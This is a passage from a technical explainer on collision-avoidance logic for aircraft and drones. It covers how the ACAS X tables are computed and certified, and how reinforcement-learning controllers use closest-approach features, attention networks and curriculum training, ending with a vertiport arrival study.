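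One step before time zero, with both aircraft at the same altitude, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.8 × 100 = 80, and climbing has an expected cost of 6 + 0.1 × 100 = 16. One cell above the intruder, climbing costs 6 and doing nothing costs 10. Two cells above, doing nothing costs 0. The next step back uses only the lowest cost at each altitude, which is 16, 6 and 0 respectively. Two steps before time zero, doing nothing at the same altitude costs 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 6 = 14, and climbing costs 6 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.1 × 16 = 12.4.

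| Steps before closest approach, same altitude | Do nothing | Climb (or descend) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 16 | climb or descend |
| 2 | 14 | 12.4 | climb or descend |
| 3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | wait |

Three steps out, it is better to wait, because the ownship may drift up or down by itself and make one direction clearly better. Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same pattern in a simplified version of the ACAS X logic, which delays its alert when the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. They report that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS has none. Their version also issues no alerts in the last 5 seconds, because it assumes that pilots need exactly 5 seconds to respond. The real ACAS X model assigns some probability to faster responses.

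The real problem may need up to 10 million states. In 2012 the computation took about 10 minutes on one processor thread of a desktop computer, and the table was about 300 MB.

### Computed, not learned by trial and error

Dynamic programming produces the ACAS X table by using the designers' model to calculate a penalty for every action in every cell. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a Massachusetts computing centre, describes this method as machine learning, but it involves no trial and error. Reinforcement learning learns only from the situations that come up in its simulated flights, so its estimates for rare ones may still be wrong. The finished ACAS X table is fixed, so the same inputs always give the same advisory.

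Apart from small errors due to the grid, the table is optimal only for the model used to compute it. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that a table computed for pilots who always respond the same way can become less safe when real pilots' responses vary. The model therefore includes a range of reaction times.

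In early simulations by Kochenderfer and colleagues, ACAS X had a risk ratio of 0.048, compared with 0.090 for TCAS, a reduction of 47%. It also issued 56% fewer advisories than TCAS to aircraft that were intentionally 500 ft apart. However, it issued over a third more advisories than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, because its model did not include such approaches.

### Choosing when the state is uncertain

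So far we have assumed that the correct row of the table is known. In flight, ACAS X has only noisy measurements, so it keeps a belief state, which is a set of possible situations with a weight for each. It then chooses an advisory using a method called QMDP, which looks up each action's score in every possible situation, averages those scores using the weights, and picks the action with the best average.

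Suppose the intruder will pass above the ownship with probability 0.6 and below it with probability 0.4. The values in the table below are negated costs, so the highest is best.

| Action | Intruder passes above (0.6) | Intruder passes below (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | −100 | −5 | −62 |
| Descend | −5 | −100 | −43 |
| Do nothing | −50 | −50 | −50 |

ACAS X would descend. If the two probabilities were equal, climbing and descending would each have an average value of −52.5, and doing nothing would be best. With these values, descending becomes the best choice at about 53%, but a system that used only the most likely situation would already descend at 51%.

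QMDP ignores the value of gathering information. It averages table values that were calculated as if the state were always known, so it accounts for the current uncertainty but assumes that there will be none from the next step on.

Slightly earlier, the ownship still has time to wait one step. Waiting carries a penalty of 1, and the right manoeuvre afterwards carries a penalty of 5. For an additional penalty of 1, the ownship could also take a measurement that reveals on which side the intruder will pass. QMDP assigns a value of −6 to waiting without the measurement and −7 to waiting with it, so it skips the measurement. But the ownship will then have to choose one step later without knowing the side, and that choice has a value of −43. Waiting without the measurement is therefore really worth −44.

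QMDP would never choose a manoeuvre to find out how far away an intruder is. This probably matters little on an airliner, where new measurements arrive about every second whatever the pilots do. It could matter more for a drone with a single camera, which may have to change course to find out the distance.

### Several intruders and coordination

ACAS X evaluates each intruder separately because a table covering two or more at once would be far too large. For each action, it takes the lowest value over all intruders, then chooses the action whose lowest value is highest.

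For instance, suppose that climbing, descending and doing nothing are worth −80, −5 and −40 against one intruder, and −5, −30 and −20 against another. The worst values for the three actions are −80, −30 and −40, so the ownship descends. This protects against the most serious threat but doesn't add up the risks, so an action worth −30 against each of three intruders gets the same value as one worth −30 against a single intruder.

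If the other aircraft has its own avoidance system, the two aircraft must not choose manoeuvres that cancel out, as the two accelerating delivery drones did. ACAS X uses the same procedure as TCAS II because both systems will be in use for many years. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends a message such as "do not climb". The other aircraft's ACAS X adds a large penalty to every climb and then chooses as usual. Katz and colleagues note that choosing the two manoeuvres jointly would be better in theory, but it needs more communication and computation and is difficult when uncertainty is high.

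Turns are harder to coordinate. Two aircraft that meet head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but when one overtakes the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross, the best combination of turns is less clear. ACAS Xu, the version for large uncrewed aircraft, therefore uses a second table, also computed by dynamic programming, to select the message.

### What acceptance required

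The developers tested ACAS X mainly in simulation. They replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. Because NMACs are rare, they also generated artificial encounters from a statistical model fitted to nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. Other tests used parallel approaches with deliberate pilot errors and unusually difficult encounters from the development of TCAS.

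Over 15 months of tuning, the team repeatedly ran the simulations, compared the results with the safety and alerting targets, and changed the cost function or other parts of the logic. Even with optimisation, the design depended on human judgement about how many unnecessary alerts were worth accepting to prevent one NMAC. Regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations all contributed.

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, then went through two flight-test campaigns. Aircraft flew 279 scripted encounters, which helped the team check the simulations and exposed several performance problems. The tests were not meant to measure collision risk, which would require far more encounters. In a later evaluation, ACAS Xa flew across the United States for nine months in ordinary traffic. The team then changed the traffic advisory logic and adjusted the software that tracks intruders.

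The American and European standards for ACAS Xa appeared in 2018. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added provisions for ACAS X to the international rules, applicable from November 2022. Since March 2025, a regulation of the European Union (2025) has allowed larger turbine aeroplanes in Europe to carry either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. Uncrewed aircraft are exempt from the regulation. The ICAO provisions came 13 years after the first FAA funding, even though ACAS Xa gives airline pilots much the same advisories as TCAS II.

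Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016), in *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, keep a simple written rule that turns the drone just enough to pass an intruder at a distance D, and use approximate dynamic programming only to adjust D during the encounter. They suggest that regulators should find the optimised version easier to certify if they already trust the rule for a range of distances. In simulation, the optimised version was safer than the rule with a fixed D and disrupted flights less, but the simulated drone had a perfect sensor.

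### Versions for uncrewed aircraft

The same method can produce tables for aircraft that climb too slowly for TCAS II. The status column below follows EUROCONTROL's April 2025 guide.

| Version | Intended for | Manoeuvres | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | airliners | vertical | approved in Europe |
| ACAS Xo | special procedures such as parallel approaches, as an addition to Xa | vertical | approved in Europe, but without operating rules |
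| ACAS Xu | large uncrewed aircraft | vertical and horizontal | standard published in 2020, not approved in Europe |
| ACAS sXu | uncrewed aircraft with a wingspan under 50 ft (15 m) | vertical and horizontal | American standard published in 2022, not approved in Europe |
| ACAS Xr | helicopters | vertical and horizontal | standard in preparation |

ACAS Xu also helps the aircraft remain well clear of traffic before collision avoidance becomes necessary. It can use on-board radar to detect aircraft without transponders, and it can fly its manoeuvres automatically. Researchers have compressed ACAS X tables into neural networks to save memory, but these networks also need checking. EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2024) announced a study of whether ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, is feasible in the European Union.

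None of these versions relies on speed changes, which many learned drone controllers use. Katz and colleagues report that studies for quadcopters and air taxis found little benefit from changing speed in the final seconds, though speed changes may be more useful for keeping aircraft apart earlier.

At least two American companies have flight-tested uncrewed-aircraft systems that use ACAS X logic. Reliable Robotics built its detect-and-avoid system around ACAS X, according to AVweb. Under an FAA contract, the company flew scripted encounters near the airport at Hollister, California, to test the system where en-route airspace meets airport traffic, and gave the data to the committees that write the American standards. The system gives alerts and guidance to a remote pilot, so the delay that caused trouble in the Global Hawk simulations is still relevant.

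Vigilant Aerospace's FlightHorizon PILOT sends its avoidance commands directly to the autopilot. Military Aerospace's *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system* describes recent flights on a six-rotor drone. One version relies on ADS-B, and a heavier one adds radar to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Both use the FAA's ACAS X algorithms. The company plans to test the system next on a larger fixed-wing drone with a range of nearly 300 miles.

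## What does a reinforcement-learning controller observe about the aircraft around it?

A neural network can take many more variables than the ACAS X table, which has room for only a handful. In *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden supply about 20 numbers for every intruder, including the positions of its next five waypoints. The designer has to decide which numbers to supply and in what form, and how to handle a changing number of aircraft with a network that usually takes a fixed number of inputs.

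### Three descriptions of one intruder

The table shows three ways to describe the earlier worked example to a network. In that example, two drones on crossing paths will pass 70.7 m apart.

| Design | Numbers the network receives |
|---|---|
| Raw states | ownship at (0, 0), heading 0°, 13 m/s; intruder at (400, 300), heading 270°, 13 m/s |
| Relative geometry | distance 500 m, bearing 53° to the right, relative velocity 13 m/s west and 13 m/s south |
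| Relative geometry with CPA features | the same, plus d_CPA = 70.7 m and t_CPA = 26.9 s |

A network given raw states has to learn that the right action depends only on the differences between the two aircraft's states. Moving the whole encounter 2 km east, for example, changes the position inputs but not the right action.

Raw states make more sense where traffic follows known routes. In *Autonomous Conflict Resolution for High-Density Urban Operations Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Santana (2023) trained a central controller to merge aircraft from several routes into one by adjusting their speeds. The controller receives each aircraft's route angle, speed and distance to the merge point. Distance divided by speed gives the arrival time, and the controller's task is mostly to compare arrival times. A straight-line d_CPA would be less useful here because the aircraft turn onto the shared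 route at the merge point. Santana varied the route angles between training episodes so that the controller would work at more than one location.

When a controller observes relative geometry, its inputs do not depend on the aircraft's absolute positions. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Both angles are measured from the ownship's heading, so rotating the whole encounter by 90° does not change these values. *Nearest-Neighbor-based Collision Avoidance for Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (Ourari, Cui and colleagues, 2021) uses distance, bearing and relative velocity, but the bearing is measured from a fixed axis. The network must therefore learn from examples to treat an encounter flown north to south the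 same way as one flown east to west.

The network still has to work out whether the aircraft will pass too close. The miss distance is

d_CPA = |r| × |sin α|

where α is the angle between the relative velocity and the line from the intruder to the ownship. In the example α is 8.1°, which gives 70.7 m. At 11.5° the miss distance would be 100 m and there would be no conflict. If the designer divides angles by 180° to bring them into the range from −1 to 1, this difference of 3.4° becomes a change of 0.019 in one input. Networks of the usual kind consist of weighted sums and simple cut-offs, so they can only approximate the multiplication, division and sine in this calculation, and they need many examples to do it accurately.

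If d_CPA and t_CPA are supplied as inputs, the network doesn't have to do this work. The two features can't replace the rest of the description, though, because they do not show on which side the intruder will pass. An intruder that starts 300 m to the east and 400 m to the north, with the same velocity as before, also gives a d_CPA of 70.7 m and a t_CPA of 26.9 s. The ownship should speed up in the original encounter, where it reaches the crossing first, but slow down in this one, where the intruder gets there first.

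Hart and Okhrin give the controller six numbers for each obstacle: its distance, its speed, two angles, the distance at the closest point of approach (d_CPA) and the time until that point (t_CPA). They compute the last two by assuming that the ownship applies no thrust or turning force. In their basic model, a turn already under way continues without that force, so the prediction can differ from that of the straight-line formula.

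### Why t_CPA needs scaling and clipping

Training works best when all inputs have a similar size. Hart and Okhrin, whose simulated vehicle moves at 1 to 2 m/s, divide distances by 15 m and times by 20 s, which brings most values close to 1. But t_CPA has no upper limit. For the two drones described earlier, which fly side by side 60 m apart and drift slowly toward each other, it is 600 s, or 30 after scaling. An input this large can outweigh all the others in the weighted sums, even though the encounter needs no action for minutes.

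An upper limit on the time to closest approach solves this and loses little useful information, since a controller that only acts within the next 30 s doesn't need to distinguish 60 s from 600 s. The designer must also decide how to handle d_CPA, the predicted miss distance. In the side-by-side case, the unclipped prediction is a miss distance of zero in 600 s. If only the time is cut to 20 s, the network's inputs falsely indicate a collision in 20 s. Mei and colleagues avoid this by calculating the distance at the clipped time, which here gives 58 m at 20 s.

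The clipped time to closest approach is still sensitive to noise. If a small error reverses the measured drift, the predicted closest distance changes only from 58 m to 60 m, but the clipped time jumps from its maximum of 20 s to zero. A time of zero can also mean either that an aircraft is at its closest point or that it passed that point a minute ago, and the network needs the distance and relative velocity to distinguish the two.

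The scaling of d_CPA also matters. Dividing it by a sensing range of 1,000 m shrinks the difference between passes at 70 m and 100 m to 0.03. Clipping d_CPA at 300 m and dividing by 300 m would make that difference 0.1, and would lose only the differences among passes beyond 300 m, which are all safe.

### Do closest-approach features help?

Hart and Okhrin write that adding d_CPA and t_CPA improved final obstacle-avoidance performance, but they give no figures. Their numerical results come from experiments that varied the training encounters, not the features. A policy trained in the common way, with obstacles placed at random, solved 70–75% of the test encounters, clearly fewer than policies trained mostly on difficult encounters. In about 36% of the random situations no manoeuvre led to a collision, and in another 24% every manoeuvre did, so a policy could learn little from more than half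 of them.

There is good reason to expect the two CPA features to help, but only to a limited extent. Both are calculated from positions and velocities that the network already receives, so they add no information. A large enough network with enough training could do without them, but they can shorten training or make a small network more accurate. A fair test would train the same network with and without the features, on the same encounters and with the same reward, and repeat this with several random starting points and training lengths. Hart and Okhrin do not report such a test of CPA features as inputs, and neither do the other studies of learned controllers discussed in this section.

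Learned controllers can work without closest-point-of-approach (CPA) features. Brittain and colleagues trained a policy without them, and it reached a risk ratio of about 0.05 in simulated air-taxi traffic over New York when at least 95% of aircraft used it. They used the near mid-air collision (NMAC) limits for crewed aircraft. This result doesn't show whether CPA features would have improved the policy or made it quicker to train.

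An experiment on a different task shows that extra inputs may not help at all. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target behind two pillars. Some policies received no data about the pillars, while others received the horizontal offset to each pillar's centre, the clearance to its surface and the height difference to its top. Hao trained both kinds of policy with two rewards, one of which penalised the arm for coming within 8 cm of a pillar. The table gives the share of attempts with a collision, first with pillars of the size used in training and then with pillars almost twice as wide.

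| Penalty for coming close | Pillar data supplied | Collisions, training size | Collisions, widest pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 6.5% | 90.4% |
| no | yes | 13.5% | 83.1% |
| yes | no | 0% | 5.3% |
| yes | yes | 0% | 1.2% or less |

Without the penalty for coming close, the pillar data made no statistically significant difference at any size, but changing the reward had a very large effect. Hao suspects that the policies had the information but no incentive to use it. The simulated arm could pass through a pillar for a penalty of only 0.2 per step, while every step of a detour also carried a penalty of 0.05. Hao did not test this explanation. It fits another experiment, in which a penalty of 10 reduced collisions at the training size from 6.5% to 1.0%, but those policies received no pillar data.

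The result applies only partly to aircraft. Hao's pillars stood in almost the same place in every attempt, so a policy could memorise their positions. An intruder can appear anywhere, and a policy with no data about it could not avoid it. The features were also current distances, not predictions of closest approach. Even so, a designer who sees no benefit from CPA features should check the reward before concluding that the features don't help.

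### Closest approach as a training signal

To compute d_CPA and t_CPA, a drone that detects obstacles only with a camera would have to detect each obstacle and track it over several frames to estimate its position and velocity, which takes time and adds errors. Mei and colleagues avoid this by training a network to predict the risk at closest approach from depth images. They calculate the risk itself only in the simulator, where the true positions and velocities are available.

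For each obstacle that will pass within a safety distance r_safe, the simulator calculates

risk = e^(−α t_CPA) × (1 − d_CPA / r_safe)²

Here α is a constant that sets how quickly the risk falls as the time to closest approach increases. The risk is zero for all other obstacles. If α is 1 per second and r_safe is 1 m, an obstacle on a direct collision course 1 s away has a risk of 0.37. If the obstacle will instead miss by 0.5 m, the risk is 0.09 when the pass is 1 s away and 0.20 when it is 0.2 s away.

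The simulator assigns these risk values to the obstacles' directions and condenses them into 34 numbers, one for each horizontal direction in the camera's field of view. The network receives the last 15 depth images, reduced to a coarse grid, and learns to predict the same 34 numbers. Training to reduce the prediction errors also adjusts the layers that process the images, which pushes them to extract motion as well as distance. The part of the network that chooses the drone's velocity receives both the predicted risk and the processed images. The reward also includes a penalty based on the true risk.

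In flight, the network works without the simulator's calculation. The drone's computer runs it in about 5 ms, with no separate tracking step. Mei and colleagues flew a small quadcopter past trees, boxes and walking people without retraining the network, but they do not report a success rate for these flights.

They did test the value of the risk prediction, by training a version without it:

| Simulated course | With risk prediction | Without |
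|---|---|---|
| 25 fixed and 25 moving obstacles | 55% of flights succeeded | 40% |
| 35 moving obstacles | 50% | 30% |

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a controller with and without closest-approach information, but the test is weak. With 20 flights per course in each condition, the success counts differed by three and four flights. Across both courses, 21 of 40 flights succeeded with risk prediction and 14 of 40 without it, and chance alone would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten. The successful flights with risk prediction also kept slightly more distance, with minimum clearances of 0.35 m and 0.31 m, compared with 0.29 m and 0.23 m without it. Removing the prediction took away both the training signal and an input to the policy, so the test cannot separate their effects.

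With this method, the network also learns the same straight-line assumption that makes d_CPA unreliable when an obstacle turns. Mei and colleagues list this as a limitation and want to add learned trajectory forecasts. Another option would be to continue the simulation and use the distance at which the obstacle actually passed as the training target, but that distance would depend on how the drone manoeuvred.

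### Fitting many intruders into a fixed network

A standard neural network needs the same number of inputs at every step, but the number of nearby aircraft changes. The most direct solution is to reserve inputs for every aircraft that could be present. Santana's controller reserves three inputs for each of ten aircraft and sets the inputs for absent aircraft to zero. This keeps all three numbers for every aircraft, but the controller cannot represent more than ten.

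The zeros can also be ambiguous. Santana scales all inputs to the range from −1 to 1, so an aircraft whose values all lie in the middle of their ranges has the same inputs as an absent one. Li and colleagues also use zeros for empty places, where a distance of zero would otherwise mean a collision. A network can learn that a full set of zeros means an empty place, but an extra input that marks each place as occupied or empty would remove the ambiguity.

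The order in which the observation lists the aircraft also matters. Santana sorts them by when they entered the area and reports that this made training more stable. Hart and Okhrin, who have at most three obstacles, sort them by t_CPA, lowest first. This works as long as the list has room for every obstacle. If a designer kept only the first few, an aircraft about to pass harmlessly at 400 m would take the place of one on course to collide in 20 s.

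### The nearest aircraft, or the nearest in each direction

Many designs include only the nearest few aircraft in the controller's observation. Ourari and colleagues include only the nearest drone. They trained up to 40 simulated drones to swap places across a circle, then tested the policy with up to 50. With 5 drones, the smallest distance between any two averaged 12.4 m. With 50, it averaged 1.67 m over five runs, just above the 1.5 m collision threshold, so some runs may have fallen below it. The policy also worked on six real quadcopters, each about 10 cm long.

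The nearest aircraft is not always the most dangerous. If a controller observes only the nearest one, an aircraft 150 m away and departing would hide another that is 500 m away and on a collision course. The inputs also change abruptly when two aircraft swap places in the distance ranking, although the traffic has barely moved. Ourari and colleagues report that drones using earlier nearest-neighbour policies tended to get stuck in large groups. They believe theirs avoids this because each drone can use its own heading as a kind of memory.

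Li and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the four intruders their network observes. One version received the four nearest, and the other received the nearest in each of four 90° sectors around the ownship, so that traffic in one direction could not fill all four places. In both versions, the network adds a correction to values from a precomputed table that accounts for every intruder within 1,000 m and is much like the one in ACAS X. The table below gives the number of NMACs (passes within 150 m) per 1,000 flight hours. Traffic density is the number of take-offs per square kilometre per hour.

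| Controller | Density 5 | Density 20 | Density 40 | Density 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 | 30.2 | 57.6 | 85.5 |
| Table, nearest intruder only | 5.0 | 8.4 | 16.3 | 29.0 |
| Table, all intruders | 4.8 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 92.3 |
| Table and network, nearest in each sector | 4.5 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 17.9 |
| Table and network, four nearest | 3.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 17.4 |

Using the four nearest intruders gave better results than using sectors up to a density of 40, where the rate was about a fifth lower. At 60, the difference was within the margin of error. Li and colleagues had expected the nearest-four design to have an advantage in training because fewer of its places stay empty. The sector design also drops the second of two aircraft approaching from the same direction, but its flights were slightly shorter. Both designs probably look better here than they would without the table, because the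 table still responds to intruders that the network does not receive.

The two rows without a network show that considering more intruders is not always safer. Up to a density of 40, the table that considered all intruders had fewer NMACs than the one that considered only the nearest. At a density of 60, it had three times as many as the nearest-only table, and more than aircraft with no avoidance system. The all-intruder table takes the worst value over all intruders for each action, as ACAS X does, and in dense traffic it kept turning away from one aircraft after another. Its flights became 7.7 times as long as the direct route, and the detours led to new encounters.

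### Recurrent networks, attention and transformers

Other designs accept any number of intruders and condense them into a fixed-length summary. A recurrent network, usually a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, processes the intruders one at a time and updates the summary after each. Designers also use LSTMs to remember past observations, but here the sequence consists of different aircraft at the same moment.

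According to Santana's review, Marc Brittain and Peng Wei moved from using the nearest few aircraft to using an LSTM. An LSTM can lose details of the aircraft it reads first, so they fed in the most distant aircraft first and the nearest last. They later replaced the LSTM with attention, which has direct access to every intruder.

Ourari and colleagues compared their design, which observes only the nearest neighbour, with an LSTM that observes all neighbours, in groups of two, four and six drones. The two achieved similar rewards, but the nearest-neighbour design learned much faster. The researchers do not rule out that a better-tuned LSTM would perform better, and six drones are too few to show how much ignoring the other neighbours would hurt performance in dense traffic.

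An attention network gives each intruder a score, calculated from the states of the ownship and the intruder with weights that it learns in training. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses these to form a weighted average of the intruders' descriptions:

share of intruder i = e^(score i) / sum of e^(score j) over all intruders j

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, three intruders get shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Their listing order makes no difference, and a fourth intruder only adds a term to the sum.

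The average loses information. Because the shares always add up to 1, two intruders with identical descriptions give the same result as one, so the network has no direct count of the traffic. If one intruder is 40° to the left and another is 40° to the right, with equal shares, their average bearing is straight ahead, where there is no aircraft. Layers that re-encode each description before the averaging can learn to distinguish such a pair from a single intruder straight ahead.

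Both learned controllers that Brittain and colleagues compared used attention, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of attention. The newer controller had a lower risk ratio for every fleet size from 100 to 500 aircraft. It used a different learning algorithm and had trained on 2.36 billion simulated steps, compared with 256 million for the older one. The older controller did better when a quarter or more of the aircraft had no avoidance system.

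A transformer applies attention several times and also between the intruders, so its description of one aircraft can take account of the others. In principle, it can represent that one intruder blocks the escape route from another. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of aircraft, so the added computation is modest for ten intruders but larger for hundreds.

Even a very large transformer can use only the observations its designers give it. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) adapted a language model with 7 billion parameters to choose whether a drone should speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The model receives a text description of its own drone and the two closest aircraft ahead, so it has no data about a faster drone catching up from behind. Sharifi and colleagues trained it on about 38,000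 decisions made by a set of written rules, which also used only those two aircraft. Training raised its agreement with the rules from 27% to 88% of test cases. Between 52% and 77% of its drones then completed their simulated flights without a near mid-air collision (NMAC), compared with 27% to 57% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. The original model takes about 0.2 s per drone for each decision, while the small network that Ourari and colleagues ran on board their quadcopters takes less than a millisecond.

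## How did a controller trained with closest-approach features perform in simulation and in flight?

In *Self-organized free-flight arrival for urban air mobility*, Waltz, Okhrin and Schultz (2024) trained a policy that receives d_CPA and t_CPA for every nearby aircraft. It steers aircraft waiting to land at a vertiport, a landing site for air taxis and drones that take off and land vertically. They tested it in simulation, with position errors and uneven traffic, and finally on real drones.

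### The airspace and its rules

The airspace is a circle with a radius of 800 m around the vertiport. Aircraft enter through four gates, in the north, east, south and west, and fly freely until their turn to land. Only the aircraft whose turn it is may enter the inner 200 m, and no other aircraft may enter during the 60 s it takes to land. All arriving aircraft fly at the same altitude, with departing traffic below them.

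Each aircraft keeps a constant speed between 10 and 16 m/s. The policy controls only the heading, which it can change by up to 5° each second. At 13 m/s, the tightest turn has a radius of 149 m, and 10 s of turning this hard moves the aircraft 53 m to the side. Real aircraft of this type can hover, but Waltz and colleagues ruled it out because hovering uses much more energy than forward flight. The task is harder as a result, since an aircraft can never stop and wait.

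They call a distance below 100 m an incident and a distance below 10 m an accident.

Under a fixed rule, the aircraft nearest to the landing zone lands next. Each aircraft can work this out from the positions of the others. The policy receives the result as an input, 1 for "land" and −1 for "wait", so it does not learn the landing order.

### Six numbers for each intruder

The table shows the six numbers the policy receives for each intruder. The last column gives their values for the earlier example of two drones on crossing paths.

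| Number | Divided by | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,000 m | 0.50 |
| Bearing from the ownship's heading | 180° | 0.30 |
| Difference in speed | 6 m/s | 0 |
| Difference in heading | 180° | −0.50 |
| d_CPA | 100 m | 0.71 |
| t_CPA | 60 s | 0.45 |

With this scaling, a d_CPA input below 1 means a predicted incident. The policy also receives the vertiport's bearing and distance. Waltz and colleagues write that including d_CPA and t_CPA improved performance, but they give no figures for a version without them, and neither do the studies in the previous section.

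### The reward

The reward for each second has four parts. The spacing part depends on D, the distance to the nearest aircraft in metres. It is −10 if D is 100 m or less, and otherwise

spacing = −5 × e^(−((D − 100) / 160.5)²)

This gives −3.4 at 200 m, −1.1 at 300 m and −0.01 at 500 m. The formula uses the actual distance, so the closest-approach prediction affects only the inputs.

The landing part gives an aircraft one point for every 10 m it gets closer to the vertiport when it is its turn, and −5 for each second it spends in the inner 200 m when it is not. The boundary part is −5 for each second at 1,000 m or more from the vertiport. The comfort part is −a⁴, where a is the turn as a fraction of the 5° limit. A full turn therefore costs 1 point and a half turn only 0.06. The total is

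reward = 3/7 × (spacing + landing) + 2/7 × (boundary + comfort)

Waltz and colleagues found the weights by trying out combinations.

The spacing penalty is the same at 95 m as at 5 m. A collision leads to a larger total penalty than a pass at 90 m only because the aircraft spend longer within 100 m of each other. At a relative speed of 26 m/s, they spend 7.7 s within that distance on a direct collision course and 3.4 s when passing at 90 m. The policy was therefore trained mainly to prevent incidents, with little extra incentive to prevent accidents.

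### Training with more and more aircraft

Every aircraft runs the same network on its own observations. One recurrent layer reads the intruders in each of the three latest observations, from the farthest to the nearest, and a second recurrent layer combines the three results.

Training lasted 2 million steps of one second each, or about 23 days of flight. The number of aircraft rose in stages:

| Training steps | Aircraft in the airspace |
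|---|---|
| first 1,000,000 | 3 to 8 |
| next 500,000 | 8 to 15 |
| last 500,000 | 15 to 25 |

In each simulated flight, the algorithm learned from only one randomly chosen aircraft, which had to wait for 200 s and then had 50 s to reach the landing zone. The other aircraft never received permission to land, so their data would have swamped the few examples of landing.

Waltz and colleagues repeated the training ten times. Average performance rose steadily and levelled off after about 1.5 million steps. When they started with 25 aircraft instead of 5, the policy made no meaningful progress. A likely reason is that the aircraft steer at random at first. With 25 aircraft scattered at random over this airspace, each has another within 100 m about a third of the time, whatever it does. With 5 aircraft the figure is about 6%, so penalties are much easier to trace to the actions that caused them.

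Training in dense traffic can also work. Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, trained drones to climb and descend through layers of cruising traffic. A policy trained from the start at 2,000 aircraft per square nautical mile, almost seven times the density of the busiest test, had fewer losses of separation in that test than policies trained at 25 or 300. But the cruising drones flew straight on, so only about 5% of the traffic was manoeuvring at any time. Increasing traffic gradually probably matters most when every aircraft is using the policy still being trained. Waltz and colleagues also compared only two schedules, so training with a constant 10 aircraft might have worked too.

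### The circling pattern

After 100,000 training steps, the aircraft circled near the gates where they had entered, and incidents were frequent. After 500,000 steps, they behaved more as they would under the final policy, but they still bunched together and sometimes entered the landing zone without permission. Under the final policy, all aircraft flew clockwise around the vertiport and headed for the landing zone when their turn came.

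The reward doesn't specify which way to circle. In some other training runs the aircraft circled anticlockwise, which worked equally well. Waltz and colleagues attribute the difference in direction to the random numbers used in training.

In a first test, twelve aircraft arrived in three waves 30 s apart, all flying at 13 m/s. None came within 300 m of another.

A straight-line prediction is useful even to aircraft flying in circles. If two aircraft follow the same circle at the same speed, the distance between them never changes, and the formulas correctly give a t_CPA of zero and a d_CPA equal to the current distance.

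The prediction is less reliable when speeds differ. Suppose two aircraft fly on the same circle with a radius of 600 m, the ownship at 16 m/s and 208 m behind an intruder at 10 m/s. The formulas predict that they will pass 127 m apart in 22 s, which would be safe. But if both stay on the circle, they will be within 100 m of each other after 18 s and collide after 35 s. Recomputing the prediction every second helps, because d_CPA falls below 100 m after 5 s, which is 13 s before the aircraft come that close.

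Predicting curved paths might give earlier warning. *Essays on deep reinforcement learning with applications to path planning and control*, a doctoral thesis (Waltz, 2025), includes a separate study in which one network forecasts the paths of nearby vehicles and a second steers using risk measures calculated from those forecasts. This method significantly reduced collisions compared with a baseline controller. The vertiport policy does not use such forecasts.

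### Eight runs with accidents, and the rule that removed them

For the main test, Waltz and colleagues ran 180 simulations, 30 at each of six traffic levels from 5 to 30 aircraft. One aircraft entered every 15 s through a random gate, at a random speed. They selected one of the ten trained policies for this test, so the results do not show how much safety varies between training runs.

Accidents occurred in 8 of the 180 runs. All 8 were among the 90 runs with 20 or more aircraft, so about one in eleven of those runs had an accident. Incidents were somewhat more common.

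Most incidents began at a gate, when an aircraft entered while another was close by. The policy can do little to prevent these incidents. Two aircraft 300 m apart that fly straight at each other, each at 13 m/s, come within 100 m of each other in 7.7 s. In that time, each can move only about 32 m sideways.

Waltz and colleagues then added a check that lets an aircraft enter through a gate only if no other aircraft is within 300 m of that gate. Otherwise it must use another gate, and if all four are blocked it cannot enter. When they repeated the simulations with this check, there were no accidents and far fewer incidents. However, 90 dense runs without an accident are still compatible with a true accident rate of about one in 30 runs.

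A simple hand-written rule thus achieved a result that the policy had not learned in 2 million training steps. Some of the earlier accidents were not the policy's fault, because the way the aircraft entered made an incident unavoidable. Waltz and colleagues argue that in real operations, arrival management would space out the traffic before it reached the gates.

But the check also moves part of the problem outside the simulated airspace. An aircraft whose gate is blocked must either fly at least 1.26 km around the edge to the next gate or wait outside without hovering, while avoiding other aircraft doing the same. The simulation includes none of this, and the reported delays exclude it because they are measured from when an aircraft enters.

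The entry check must have intervened often. Fifteen seconds after entering, an aircraft is at most 240 m from its gate, so the gate is still blocked if the next aircraft uses the same gate, which happens a quarter of the time. The result without accidents is for the policy, the entry check and the landing rule combined, and it depends on someone managing the traffic outside.

The study also leaves open whether learning was necessary. Once the circling pattern is known, a designer could write it as a fixed procedure, and Waltz and colleagues cite an earlier vertiport design with prescribed rings and directions. They argue that learned policies adapt better than fixed rules, but they did not compare their policy with a rule-based one.

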